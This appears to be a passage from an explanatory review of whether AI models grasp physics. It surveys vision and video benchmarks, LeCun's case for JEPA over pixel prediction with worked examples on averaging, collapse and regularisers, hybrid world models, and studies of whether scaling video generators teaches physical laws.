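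People averaged 91% on the questions that remained. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The selection of questions favored people over the models, so the best model is at least level with an individual person on these questions. The models did less well when they had to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got all four variants right on four tries each in 92.4% of families, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%. There is no comparable human score because people were not given the same sixteen tries.

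Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting for 23%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the language models being tested, labeled the errors, but a second judge from Google put the perception share at 72%.

More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its reliability rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. Across all 18 models, extra effort added an average of 30 percentage points on logical deduction and 2 on counting objects. This is probably because a model can correct a logical mistake by reasoning further, but can't recover an object it failed to register.

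Questions that are harder for people also tend to be easier for models, a pattern LeCun has described for years. Across question categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting and reading text in images among the easiest tasks.

It is weaker support for his conclusion, because the gap is closing within one line of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 74% for reliability on vision questions and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%, though the margins of error just overlap because there are only 51 families of vision questions. Counting mugs is also a very different task from predicting how they fall. Only 4 of the 136 families, sixteen questions in all, test physical common sense. Extra reasoning added about 14 points on those questions, between the gains for logic and for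 counting, as one would expect if they depend on both reasoning and vision.

Models have more room to improve on harder visual tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides perception into 21 abilities, and no model scored above 45% on recognising the content of text or above 50% on visual reasoning. On 16% of its 2,876 items, all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added failed in all three runs.

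*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests models on tasks closer to everyday physics, such as judging whether an object will fit somewhere, whether a person can reach it, or what makes a mechanism move. It classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models, attributing 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Another 41% were failures to infer something that the picture implies but doesn't show, such as how many objects are hidden from view, and poor perception can't explain all of these. On tasks that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause.

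### Measuring motion

Describing a moving object is easier than saying how fast it moves. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, showed 21 vision-language models short clips, gave them one real measurement and asked for another. Suppose the model learns that a ball is 0.2 metres wide. If the ball spans 40 pixels, each pixel stands for 0.005 metres. A ball crossing 300 pixels a second is then moving at

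300 × 0.005 = 1.5 metres per second.

The same scale converts sizes and accelerations, as long as the object stays at the same distance from the camera. For objects that move nearer or farther, the researchers also supplied depths.

Li and colleagues scored each answer against ten tolerances, ranging from an error of 90% of the true value down to 5%, and averaged the results. An answer that is 35% out meets six of the ten and scores 60. People judging a sample of the clips by eye scored 55.6. The best model, ChatGPT-5.1, came close with 53.1, but the human score is low, and a program that measured pixels exactly would easily beat both. Larger models did better. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 29 with 2 billion parameters, 39 with 8 billion and 46 with 32 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone is insufficient, but three rising scores are not enough to establish that.

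Li and colleagues then removed the video from a subset of 161 questions and kept the text. ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56 to 39, so it had been using the video, but it could still get most of its score by guessing typical sizes and speeds. Grok 4.1 lost only 3 points, and ChatGPT-5 scored 17 points higher without the video.

In another variant, they kept the video and multiplied the given measurement by a factor between 0.001 and 700. If the ball in the example were 140 metres wide, the right answer would be 1,050 metres per second. ChatGPT-5.1's score dropped to 15, because the models' answers stayed close to ordinary speeds. The models seem to have failed to apply a simple rule, but a sensible person might also take a 140-metre ball for a typing error. Li and colleagues give no human score for this variant.

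The researchers tried to help the models by splitting each question into steps, asking for the object's size in pixels, then the scale, then the target in pixels, then the answer. Only 3 of the 21 models improved, and ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56 to 28. Most of the leading models couldn't reliably measure the picture, though any of them can do the one multiplication that the physics in this task requires.

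*QuantiPhy* covers only rigid objects that move without turning, in front of a fixed camera, and the models it tested are now a year old. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of testing to mechanics in both simulated and real scenes, and includes world models as well as vision-language models. Poor results for language models don't mean that other designs do better. On one test with identical starting frames, a vision-language model beat the video generators.

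### Telling possible events from impossible ones

*IntPhys 2* tests whether a model can spot violations of physics. Its 1,416 realistic computer-generated clips cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. The clips come in sets of four that share the same events. In one set, a silver ball rolls straight down a path, which is possible only if no brick stands in the way. A model therefore can't succeed by learning which movements look odd.

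In 2025 the best language model on this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, against 96.4% for people and 50% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 53.8%, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro was also near chance. Even on the easy clips, with simple shapes and bright colours, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 64%. The test conditions were slightly uneven, since people watched ten normal clips beforehand and the researchers took a majority vote of three, while the models had no practice but received credit for their best run. Neither difference comes close to explaining a gap of 40 points. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the scores don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do.

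Some models fail this kind of test even though part of the network captures the relevant evidence. A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which takes those lists as input. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) examined the numbers at several stages on *IntPhys 2* and a similar test. They found that the encoders captured cues about whether a scene was plausible, but the language model often failed to use them. They blame the connection between the two parts.

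Newer models still make mistakes of this type when they judge generated videos. In an example from *PhyGround* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a falling frisbee full marks for gravity, while people gave it the lowest mark because it did not fall as a real one would. In another, two steel ball bearings collide and come to rest. People found this realistic, but Gemini gave it the lowest mark for violating the conservation of momentum. Momentum is conserved if the balls arrive with equal and opposite momentum, but people may still have been too generous, because real steel balls would normally bounce.

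A clip in *Physion-Eval* (2026) shows a hydraulic press crushing a frosted cucumber. The human reviewer noticed large chunks of ice breaking off. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrongly reported that the frost stayed on the cucumber like a fixed texture, which would have been bad physics. This example was hand-picked, so it illustrates the fault without showing how common it is.

### Seeing, knowing and applying

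Lack of physical knowledge is the least supported of the three explanations. Gemini could name conservation of momentum and state that frost should break up with the thing it covers, and the arithmetic in *QuantiPhy* is trivial. Poor perception is the best supported. It was the largest cause of error in both studies that sorted wrong answers by cause, and extra reasoning barely reduced perceptual errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

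Models can also fail to apply what they have seen. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) isolates this fault by showing a model examples of objects obeying an impossible rule, then asking what will happen in a new case, so remembered facts about the real world don't help. Many models struggled to infer the rule from the pictures and relied on text instead. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model likewise missed the detail that mattered, and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) scores a model's account of what it saw separately from its verdict on whether the clip is possible, and doesn't give a high score for a lucky verdict. If more benchmarks did this, it would be easier to estimate what share of errors each of the two faults causes.

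This means text contains more physics than LeCun expected when he made his claim about data. The models' main weakness is extracting facts from images, which developers can work on with more and better visual training. The improvement between two versions of GPT-6 suggests they are doing so.

However, perception and physical knowledge can't be sharply separated. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 16% of the failures involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring. A person counts the keys by assuming that each one continues behind the next, which is a small piece of physical knowledge. A mistake that a judge labels "perception" may therefore reflect a gap in physical understanding, and LeCun could fairly cite some of those errors as evidence for his view.

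## Predicting pixels or predicting representations

LeCun thinks machines have a weak grasp of the physical world partly because engineers train them to predict the wrong thing. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the paper that proposed JEPA, he wrote that it is "essentially impossible" to predict every pixel of every future frame of a video. The texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond are too irregular to forecast for long, at least without enormous resources. People manage by predicting in less detail. A driver can't say exactly where the car will be in twenty minutes, because that depends on traffic lights and other cars, but can say roughly when it will arrive. LeCun wants machines to leave out details in the same way, which a model can't do if it must produce the whole picture.

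LeCun repeated the argument in February 2024, when OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world. He wrote that generating pixels to model the world for action was "wasteful and doomed to failure". Landymore, in *Sora Not Sorry*, quotes him comparing it to "analysis by synthesis", a largely abandoned idea that a machine could recognise things by recreating them. According to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*, he called pixel-level prediction "a terrible idea" if the goal is a world model for recognition or planning, though he did not deny that it could make good films.

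He objected that predicting pixels is wasteful, and that nobody can list everything a video might show next, a point he later put to Adam Brown. Diffusion models have largely dealt with the objection about uncertainty, so most of what remains of the argument is about waste.

### The average of two futures

Suppose a ball rolls towards a fork and ends at position −1 or +1 with equal chance. A model has to name one position, *m*, and its score is the squared error. On average this comes to

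½(*m* − 1)² + ½(*m* + 1)² = *m*² + 1.

The best prediction is *m* = 0, which gives an average error of 1. Predicting a position where the ball could end up, such as +1, gives an average error of 2. Training therefore pushes the model to predict the middle of the fork, where the ball never goes.

In pixels, the best single prediction is an average picture with two half-transparent balls, because each branch has a ball in it in half of the recordings. For a leaf that might be in any of a hundred places, the best picture is a green smear. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) say this averaging is why image models that make a single prediction produce blurry results.

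A diffusion model escapes by drawing one future at random. Its training still uses squared error, so at each step the network still predicts an average. But it averages only over the answers that fit the noisy picture in front of it, and that picture becomes more informative as the noise falls. For the fork, mix the answer with random noise from a standard bell curve:

*x* = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × answer,

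where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean answer). The guess with the smallest squared error is then tanh(*tx*/(1 − *t*)²), where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the noisy value *x* is 0.5, the guess changes like this:

| *t* | Best guess of the ball's final position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 |

At first the guess is the useless average. Later the noisy value leans to one side, and the guess moves to that side. If the program follows these guesses exactly, positive starting noise leads to +1 and negative starting noise to −1, so each outcome comes up half the time and the ball never stops in the middle. Sora 2 applies the same principle to whole videos, as its developers explained to Sequoia Capital in *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*.

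Dawid and LeCun also argued that nobody knows how to represent a proper probability distribution over data with so many continuous values. They said that a distribution over the next hundred words of a text isn't feasible either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10^470 such passages, too many for any computer to list. Yet language models constantly write hundred-word passages by sampling, and diffusion models likewise produce videos without listing the alternatives. LeCun had already granted in 2022 that several kinds of generative model reduce blur, though he thought the problem of representing uncertainty remained. Sampling doesn't guarantee that a model has the right probabilities, but it removes the reason to think the model must predict the average.

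### What the training score rewards

The complaint about waste is harder to dismiss. A frame of 1280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 of them, and a ball 30 pixels wide covers about 700. If a model draws the ball in the wrong place, it gets about 1,400 pixels wrong, half where the ball should be and half where it shouldn't. Now put a tree in the background that fills a third of the frame. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, suppose the ball's pixels are wrong by 1 and the leaves' by only 0.1. The squared errors are

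ball: 1,400 × 1² = 1,400

leaves: 307,200 × 0.1² = 3,072.

Slightly wrong leaves add more than twice as much to the prediction error as a completely misplaced ball. Drawing samples doesn't remove the imbalance. To produce plausible leaves, a network has to learn what leaves look like and how they flutter, which takes parameters and training time it could have used to predict the ball.

This argument assumes that the network has limited capacity. A network with enough parameters can learn about both, and the leaves aren't pure distraction, since their movement indicates the wind. So the calculation supports the milder reading of "dead end", that generation is an inefficient way to reach physical understanding, much better than the claim that generation can't lead to it.

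### How a JEPA learns

V-JEPA, which Meta released in 2024, trains without labels, text or pixel reconstruction, according to the lecture notes *JEPA*.

1. The program takes a clip and hides large blocks of it.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into a representation, *s*ₓ.
3. A target encoder receives the whole clip and computes a representation of the hidden blocks, *s*ᵧ.
4. A predictor takes *s*ₓ, along with the positions of the hidden blocks, and outputs a guess at *s*ᵧ.
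5. The score is the distance between the guess and *s*ᵧ. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make it smaller.

The score favors encoders that ignore the leaves, because anything unpredictable in *s*ᵧ increases the distance. V-JEPA 2 first trains this way on video with no record of anyone's actions, then uses a smaller amount of robot data, according to the abstract quoted by Language Log.

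### Collapse

The easiest way to make the distance zero is for both encoders to give every clip the same representation. The predictor then always outputs the right list of numbers, but the list contains no information about the clip. Researchers call this collapse. LeCun notes that a model that makes a single prediction of the data itself can't collapse, because the real footage fixes the target. A JEPA produces its own target, so it needs a safeguard against collapse.

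V-JEPA's safeguard is a moving average. The program never trains the target encoder directly. After each step, it sets the target encoder's parameters to

*m* × (their old values) + (1 − *m*) × (the encoder's current values),

with *m* just below 1. If *m* is 0.999, a change in the encoder takes 693 steps to carry halfway through to the target. Training therefore can't simplify the target directly to make the guess easier. This works well in practice, but it doesn't rule out collapse, because two constant encoders would still get a perfect score.

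LeCun's 2022 paper favours VICReg, a method that adds penalties computed over a batch of clips. A variance penalty applies when a number in the representation barely changes from clip to clip, as happens in a collapse. A covariance penalty applies when two numbers rise and fall together. Suppose four clips have the representations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both numbers vary, but the second repeats the first, and their covariance is 1. With (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the covariance is 0 and each number carries separate information.

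Two numbers can have zero covariance and still depend on each other. In the pairs (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the second number is the square of the first, yet the covariance is 0. VICReg reduces this problem by using a small extra network to expand the representation into a longer list of numbers, then computing its penalties on that list.

*LeJEPA* (2025) compares the search for safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole". It lists four weaknesses and finds at least two of them in every established type of method. Some methods can reach a perfect score with a degenerate representation, some need computing resources that grow with the square of the batch size or the representation's length, some are sensitive to the data and settings, and some lack theoretical guarantees.

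*LeJEPA*'s regulariser pushes the representations towards a standard bell curve in every direction. The program projects a batch of clips onto many random directions, getting one number per clip for each direction, and applies a penalty if those numbers don't follow the curve. If every clip has the same representation, the numbers form a spike instead. If the second number in each representation repeats the first, the difference between them is always zero, so the direction that measures this difference also produces a spike. Making one number in the representation the square of another distorts the curve too. The method therefore needs no moving average. The title of *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) indicates that work on preventing collapse continues.

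All these safeguards make a representation vary from clip to clip, but they don't make it vary with the physics. A representation of only the room's colour scheme and furniture could vary widely and still be easy to predict. LeCun acknowledges that the design of the encoders and predictor implicitly determines which information the representation keeps. He suggests adding outputs that learn to predict variables known to matter for the task, which would reintroduce some human guidance.

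### The fork in representation space

If a JEPA's representation does keep the ball's position, a predictor that outputs a single guess minimizes the same sum as before, and with squared error its best guess is again 0. V-JEPA measures the absolute distance instead, but this doesn't help because the average error, ½|*m* − 1| + ½|*m* + 1|, is 1 for every *m* between −1 and 1. A guess in the middle therefore has the same average error as a guess at either real outcome.

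A JEPA with this kind of predictor avoids averaging only if its encoder has dropped whatever is uncertain. That is fine for leaves, but at the fork the uncertain part is where the ball goes, which someone trying to catch it needs to know.

LeCun's answer is a latent variable, *z*, an extra input to the predictor that holds information that can't be inferred from the past. In his example, a car approaches a fork, and *z* is 0 if it goes left and 1 if it goes right. During training, the program finds the value of *z* that gives the smallest error for what happened. When the outcome is still unknown, it can try both values and get a definite prediction for each.

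The variable *z* must not hold too much information. If it had as many numbers as the representation, the predictor could ignore the past and copy *z* to its output. Every future would then have zero error for some *z*, including one in which the car vanishes. If *z* can take only *K* values, at most *K* futures can have zero error. LeCun suggested making *z* discrete, short, sparse or noisy, but called the choice a "somewhat open question".

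The predictors in V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 have no latent variable of this kind, so they leave out the part of LeCun's design that handles several possible futures. In a diffusion model, the starting noise does this job. In the worked example, its sign determined which branch the ball took. Generators currently handle multiple futures better, although a JEPA could use the same method on representations instead of pixels.

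### Theorems about simpler networks

Three papers compare the two training goals mathematically. All three use linear networks, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, because researchers can solve these networks exactly.

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) starts from the known fact that a linear network trained to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them keeps the patterns along which pixels vary most. In photographs of birds, the brightness of the sky changes thousands of pixels and the shape of the beak changes a few dozen, so the network keeps information about the sky rather than the beak.

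To test how much this matters, they filtered small photographs before training a classifier on them. The classifier identified 45% of test images when they kept only the strongest patterns, which account for 90% of the pixel variation, and 55% when they kept only the weakest, which account for 20%. (The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) A network that learns by redrawing images picks up the weak patterns last, and exponentially more slowly. The conflict between redrawing images and recognizing them nearly disappears when the images have no backgrounds, and gets worse with higher resolution and more categories.

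They also trained pairs of networks that reconstructed images equally well, giving one network in each pair an extra training signal from the image labels. On a dataset with ten categories, networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. So a sharp picture is poor evidence that the network's representation is useful, which is a good reason to be careful about judging a video generator's understanding by how its videos look.

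The same experiment also supports the other side, because the better network reconstructed images no worse. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that an encoder with enough capacity can encode both the strong and the weak patterns, and will do so by the end of training. The capacity it needs grows with the resolution and the complexity of the background. These conclusions support the argument for scaling.

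Hiding parts of the image during training helped in many cases, but adding random Gaussian noise provably made no difference. The proof is for a linear network that compresses the image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it in one step. It doesn't cover diffusion models, which also learn by removing Gaussian noise but use deep networks and many levels of noise.

In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) found that in deep linear networks, JEPA training with a separate target encoder favours features with high regression coefficients. A feature's regression coefficient measures how much its later value changes for each unit of change in its earlier value. It equals the covariance of the two values divided by the variance of the earlier one.

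Suppose the flutter of the leaves has a variance of 100 and a covariance with its later value of 10, which gives a regression coefficient of 0.1. The ball's position has a variance of 1 and a covariance with its later value of 0.9, which gives a coefficient of 0.9. Judged by covariance, the leaves are about eleven times as important as the ball, but judged by regression coefficient, the ball is nine times as important as the leaves. The result provides a mechanism for LeCun's intuition, at least in the simplified setting that the researchers could solve.

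Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* that neither goal is always better. They studied data with a few important features and many irrelevant ones. In training, the program distorts each example in ways that indicate what the network should ignore. A reconstruction network has to recover the original from the distorted version, while a joint-embedding network has to give two distorted versions of the same example the same representation, under a constraint that prevents collapse.

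The question is how strongly the program must distort the irrelevant features before the network drops them. Take one important feature with a variance of 1, and suppose that ordinary distortions add another 1 to it and nothing to the irrelevant feature. With unlimited data, Van Assel and colleagues' formulas then require extra distortion of the irrelevant feature above these levels, in multiples of that feature's own variance:

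| Variance of the irrelevant feature | Joint embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 199 |

Reconstruction works better when the irrelevant feature is weaker than the important one, and joint embedding works better when it is stronger. Van Assel and colleagues expect strong irrelevant features in most real data. If the data is distorted less than required, more of it doesn't help either method, although it does help a network that learns from labels. Video may be a favourable case because some of the distortion happens naturally over time, as the leaves move unpredictably from one frame to the next while the ball stays the same object.

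They also tested deep networks on photographs with increasing amounts of damage, such as blur and noise. From the mildest damage to the worst, the accuracy of MAE, a reconstruction network, fell by an average of 25.1%, while that of two joint-embedding networks, DINO and BYOL, fell by 10.5% and 12.4%. DINO and MAE use the same general type of network, so comparing them is more informative than comparing MAE with BYOL.

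These results give LeCun's preference some empirical support, but the two papers that include tests on photographs measured how well networks recognise what is in them. Results for physics could differ. The position of a large moving object affects many pixels, so a network that keeps the strongest patterns might keep it. The fine detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog matters for recognition but has little to do with how either dog falls.

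### The case for keeping the pixels

The most direct reply to LeCun is that predicting pixels keeps a model's representations tied to what it observes. *Critiques of World Models* (2025), by Eric Xing and colleagues, makes this argument, and *PAN* (2025) develops it for a working video model. *PAN* argues that a model which learns only in representation space can collapse, lose information because nothing limits what it discards, and depend on brittle safeguards. It argues that requiring the model to produce the observation prevents these problems, and reports that training was smooth.

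*PAN* also relies on a theorem from *Critiques of World Models*, that a model which predicts observations well must predict representations well, but not the reverse. The idea is easy to reconstruct. If an encoder never magnifies the difference between two frames by more than a factor *L*, then

distance between representations ≤ *L* × distance between frames.

If a predicted frame is close to the real one, their representations are therefore also close. But close representations don't guarantee close frames, because a collapsed encoder gives the same representation even to frames that have nothing in common.

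This doesn't answer the complaint about waste. The guarantee is useful only when the predicted frame is close to the real one, and LeCun argues that leaves and ripples prevent that. In the tree example, a total error of 3,072 could come entirely from imperfect leaves, or from better leaves and a ball in the wrong place, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Another reply is that most video generators work on a compressed code, so they already leave some things out. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, point out that these codes preserve fine visual detail. Typical generators also have no separate summary of the state of the world, such as where each object is and how fast it is moving. They use the whole record of past frames instead, which takes more computation as a video gets longer. Compression reduces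 the waste, but the model still has to predict details that LeCun would let it ignore, such as the leaves.

The best argument for predicting pixels is that it can teach a model about small details that have large effects. Imagine a lamp hanging from a thin wire. The wire covers perhaps 200 pixels, so drawing it badly adds little to a generator's training error. But if the wire snaps and the lamp falls, thousands of pixels change, and a generator that represents the wire can predict them better. Training therefore favors learning about the wire, provided that the fall appears in the same clip.

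A JEPA has that incentive too, as long as its representation includes the lamp's fall. LeCun considers the freedom to discard information JEPA's main advantage, but here it creates a risk. If the fall is hard to predict, the encoder can also reduce the error by leaving it out, and then the model no longer needs information about the wire to make its prediction. The variance penalty doesn't prevent this, because other features can supply the variation. A generator can't leave the fall out, because the lamp on the floor is part of the picture it has to produce.

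### Hybrids

Several groups now combine the two goals. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, took Wan2.2, an existing video generator, and froze its parameters. Beside it they built a second branch that predicts how V-JEPA 2's representation of the scene will change. They chose V-JEPA 2 because earlier research had found signs of intuitive physics in its representations. The two branches exchange information as they run, so the predicted representation can influence the picture and the picture can influence the representation. Training minimises

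error in the video + α × error in the representation,

where α sets the weight of the new branch. The representation error produced much larger adjustments than the video error, which threatened to destabilise training. The researchers therefore raised α gradually from zero, and reset it to zero whenever the adjustments grew too large.

Both branches use flow matching, so Phantom can sample different futures in representation space, which V-JEPA 2's predictor can't do. In one example, a rubber ball hits the floor and stops in Wan2.2's video but bounces in Phantom's. In another, Wan2.2's video shows juice in the bottom of a glass before anyone has poured it.

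Shen and colleagues trained the new parts on about 400,000 clips not chosen for their physics. They report improvements over Wan2.2 of 50.4% in physical common sense on the VideoPhy test and 33.9% on the Physics-IQ test. The improvement on VideoPhy's successor, VideoPhy-2, was only 2.6%. These figures compare Phantom with the original generator, so they don't separate the benefit of V-JEPA 2's representations from that of extra parameters and training. A fairer comparison would give the generator a second branch of the same size that predicts something else.

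Other hybrids use representations only to guide a generator. Shen and colleagues describe VideoREPA, which pushes a generator's internal representations towards those of a separate video model, and VideoJAM, which trains a generator on motion as well as appearance. If such additions help under a fair comparison, predicting the video alone was not the most efficient way to learn about motion. That would support LeCun's view of the training goal, but the improved system would still be a generative model.

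*PAN 2* (Xing, 2026) uses a pretrained language model to predict what will happen next, as a structured description with times attached, and a diffusion model to predict what it will look like. The description can leave out details such as leaves, as LeCun wants, while the diffusion model keeps the system tied to observable consequences.

Some representation learning also uses pixel prediction. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) first trains a target encoder to reconstruct hidden pixels, then freezes it. Using this frozen encoder in place of a moving one prevents the target from collapsing during the training that follows.

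## Does scaling video generators teach them physical laws?

A model that learns to generate video of a falling lamp may also learn what makes lamps fall. OpenAI was counting on something like this when it presented Sora in February 2024. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) quotes its description of video models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The reasoning is that to predict the next frame well, a model must capture how objects move, that they fall down and not up, and how juice changes the colour of water. On this reasoning, larger models and more video should bring better physics.

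If that is right, physical errors should shrink as generators grow, including for events outside the range of the training videos, where stored examples are no help.

### Inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in a two-dimensional simulation they fully controlled. In one set of videos, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. In another, two balls collide without losing energy. In the third, a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity. For each set, they trained diffusion generators with Sora's general design from scratch, varying the model size from 22.5 million to 310 million parameters and the training data from 30,000 to 3 million videos.

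The generator received three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and produced the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then found the balls by their colour, calculated their speeds and compared them with the simulator's.

Scaling made the predictions more accurate within the training range. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and the least data to 0.012 with the 310-million-parameter model and the most data. That left almost no room for improvement, because the measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos.

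For balls with sizes or speeds outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data didn't reliably help. The middle-sized model's error fell from 0.433 with 30,000 videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better, even though the law being tested is very simple, that a moving ball keeps the same speed.

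### Copying the nearest example

To see what the models were doing instead, Kang and colleagues then trained one on videos of very slow and very fast balls, leaving out the speeds in between. When the opening frames showed a ball at a middling speed, the model sped it up or slowed it down until it resembled one of the training groups. As the researchers narrowed the gap between the groups, the model began to generate the missing speeds correctly.

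Another model was trained only on videos of fast balls, including mirrored copies in which the balls moved the other way. Given a slow ball rolling right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction partway. A model trained without the mirrored videos never did this. Both models seem to have matched the input to a similar training example and continued that.

The researchers compared features in pairs to find out which mattered most for similarity. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a square right after the opening frames, and this kind of switch happened in all 1,400 tests. Colour therefore mattered more than shape. Repeating the test with other pairs gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape, from most to least important.

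The training videos in that test fit two rules equally well, that blue objects are squares and that objects keep their shape. A physicist would expect the second rule to hold, but the models' videos always followed the first. This could help explain why objects in commercial generators' videos sometimes change shape.

### New combinations of familiar things

The models did much better when the parts of a scene were familiar and only the combination was new. Kang and colleagues tested this in a busier simulator, where balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which makes 70 combinations. They kept ten of these out of training and had people mark the generated videos that looked physically wrong.

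| Combinations in training | Training videos | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

All three models were the same size and trained for the same number of steps, so the gain came from variety rather than longer training. Model size also mattered. A model about a fifth as large, trained on 60 combinations, got 24% of the new combinations wrong.

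These results don't transfer directly to generators trained on natural video. Kang and colleagues trained their models on one small world, whereas internet footage shows balls at a wide range of speeds and distances from the camera. A test outside the training range of their models might be well inside Sora's. Their findings suggest that broader training data would help, since their models handled small gaps in the data. But no collection of videos can include every combination of speed, material, viewpoint and lighting. Their largest model is also much smaller, with about a sixtieth of the parameters of Alibaba's Wan2.2, a leading open generator.

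The experiment also doesn't show whether the models failed because they generate pixels. Kang and colleagues tested only video generators, and a JEPA trained on the same clips might fail to extrapolate in the same way. Any system that relies on a camera would make some of these errors. For example, if a ball is less than a pixel wider than a gap, the picture doesn't show whether it will fit through.

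### What a large generator can do untrained

Large commercial models provide evidence for optimism. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the video it generated carried out the task. They generated twelve videos for each of 62 kinds of task, from outlining objects to showing how things float or burn, and measured seven tasks in more detail. Nobody had trained Veo 3 specifically for these tasks.

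One task was to solve mazes on a five-by-five grid. Veo 3 solved 78% of them within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Google hasn't published the size or training data of either model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

Counting success over ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. A generator with a 14% chance of success per video would also solve about 78% of mazes in ten tries, because 1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78. This hardly matters for mazes, because a program can pick out the correct video, which it can't do for a falling cup. But mazes test planning more than physics, since the only physical law they involve is that walls are solid.

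### Generated video against real recordings

Kevin Swersky, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos worked on both the Veo study and Physics-IQ, the test that Motamed and colleagues introduced. The Physics-IQ results, which were for earlier generators, were much less encouraging.

The researchers filmed 66 experiments from three angles. In one experiment, a rubber duck is in the way of a chain of dominoes. Each recording lasts eight seconds. A generator receives the first three seconds, or just the last frame of those three seconds, and has to produce the remaining five. Most generators also receive a description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome.

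Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much movement occurs, and the fourth compares pixels. Suppose movement covers 100 small squares of the real video and 100 of the generated one, with 60 squares in common. The overlap is 60/(100 + 100 − 60) = 0.43. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed each one twice. If the two real takes overlap by 0.80, 0.43 is 54% of what a generator could reasonably achieve.

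Sora, Runway Gen 3, Pika 1.0 and the other generators of the time did badly. The best score was 29.5%, on a scale where a second real take of the same scene would score 100%. Scores were also unrelated to how realistic the videos looked.

Later work found that part of the problem lay in the test. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear instructions for 69 of the 198 test videos. For example, one description mentioned a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate how fast. In 59 videos, the measures picked up movement unrelated to the experiment. The researchers rewrote the instructions in the form each generator's developer recommends, removed the stray movement and gave every video equal weight.

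They then ran six newer generators through both versions. Better instructions raised most of the scores, so the original test had partly measured how well the generators understood the instructions. Removing stray movement lowered all the scores. Wan2.2 dropped from first to third in the ranking, and 4 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Rädsch and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI's Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, under the same name. A small lead on a test like this is poor evidence that one generator understands more physics than another.

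### Scores in 2026

Newer benchmarks test individual physical laws. *PhyGround* had 459 people rate videos from eight generators and kept the ratings of the 352 who passed quality checks. Wan2.2 and Google's Veo 3.1 tied for first place with 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. Veo was better with fluids and light, and Wan with solid objects. Across all eight generators, solid objects were the hardest category (2.79 on average) and light the easiest (3.24).

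The prompts in *PhyGround* state the outcome, for instance that a ball reaches the edge of the table and falls off. This makes the ratings easier to compare, but the test then measures whether a generator can show an event correctly, not whether it can predict it.

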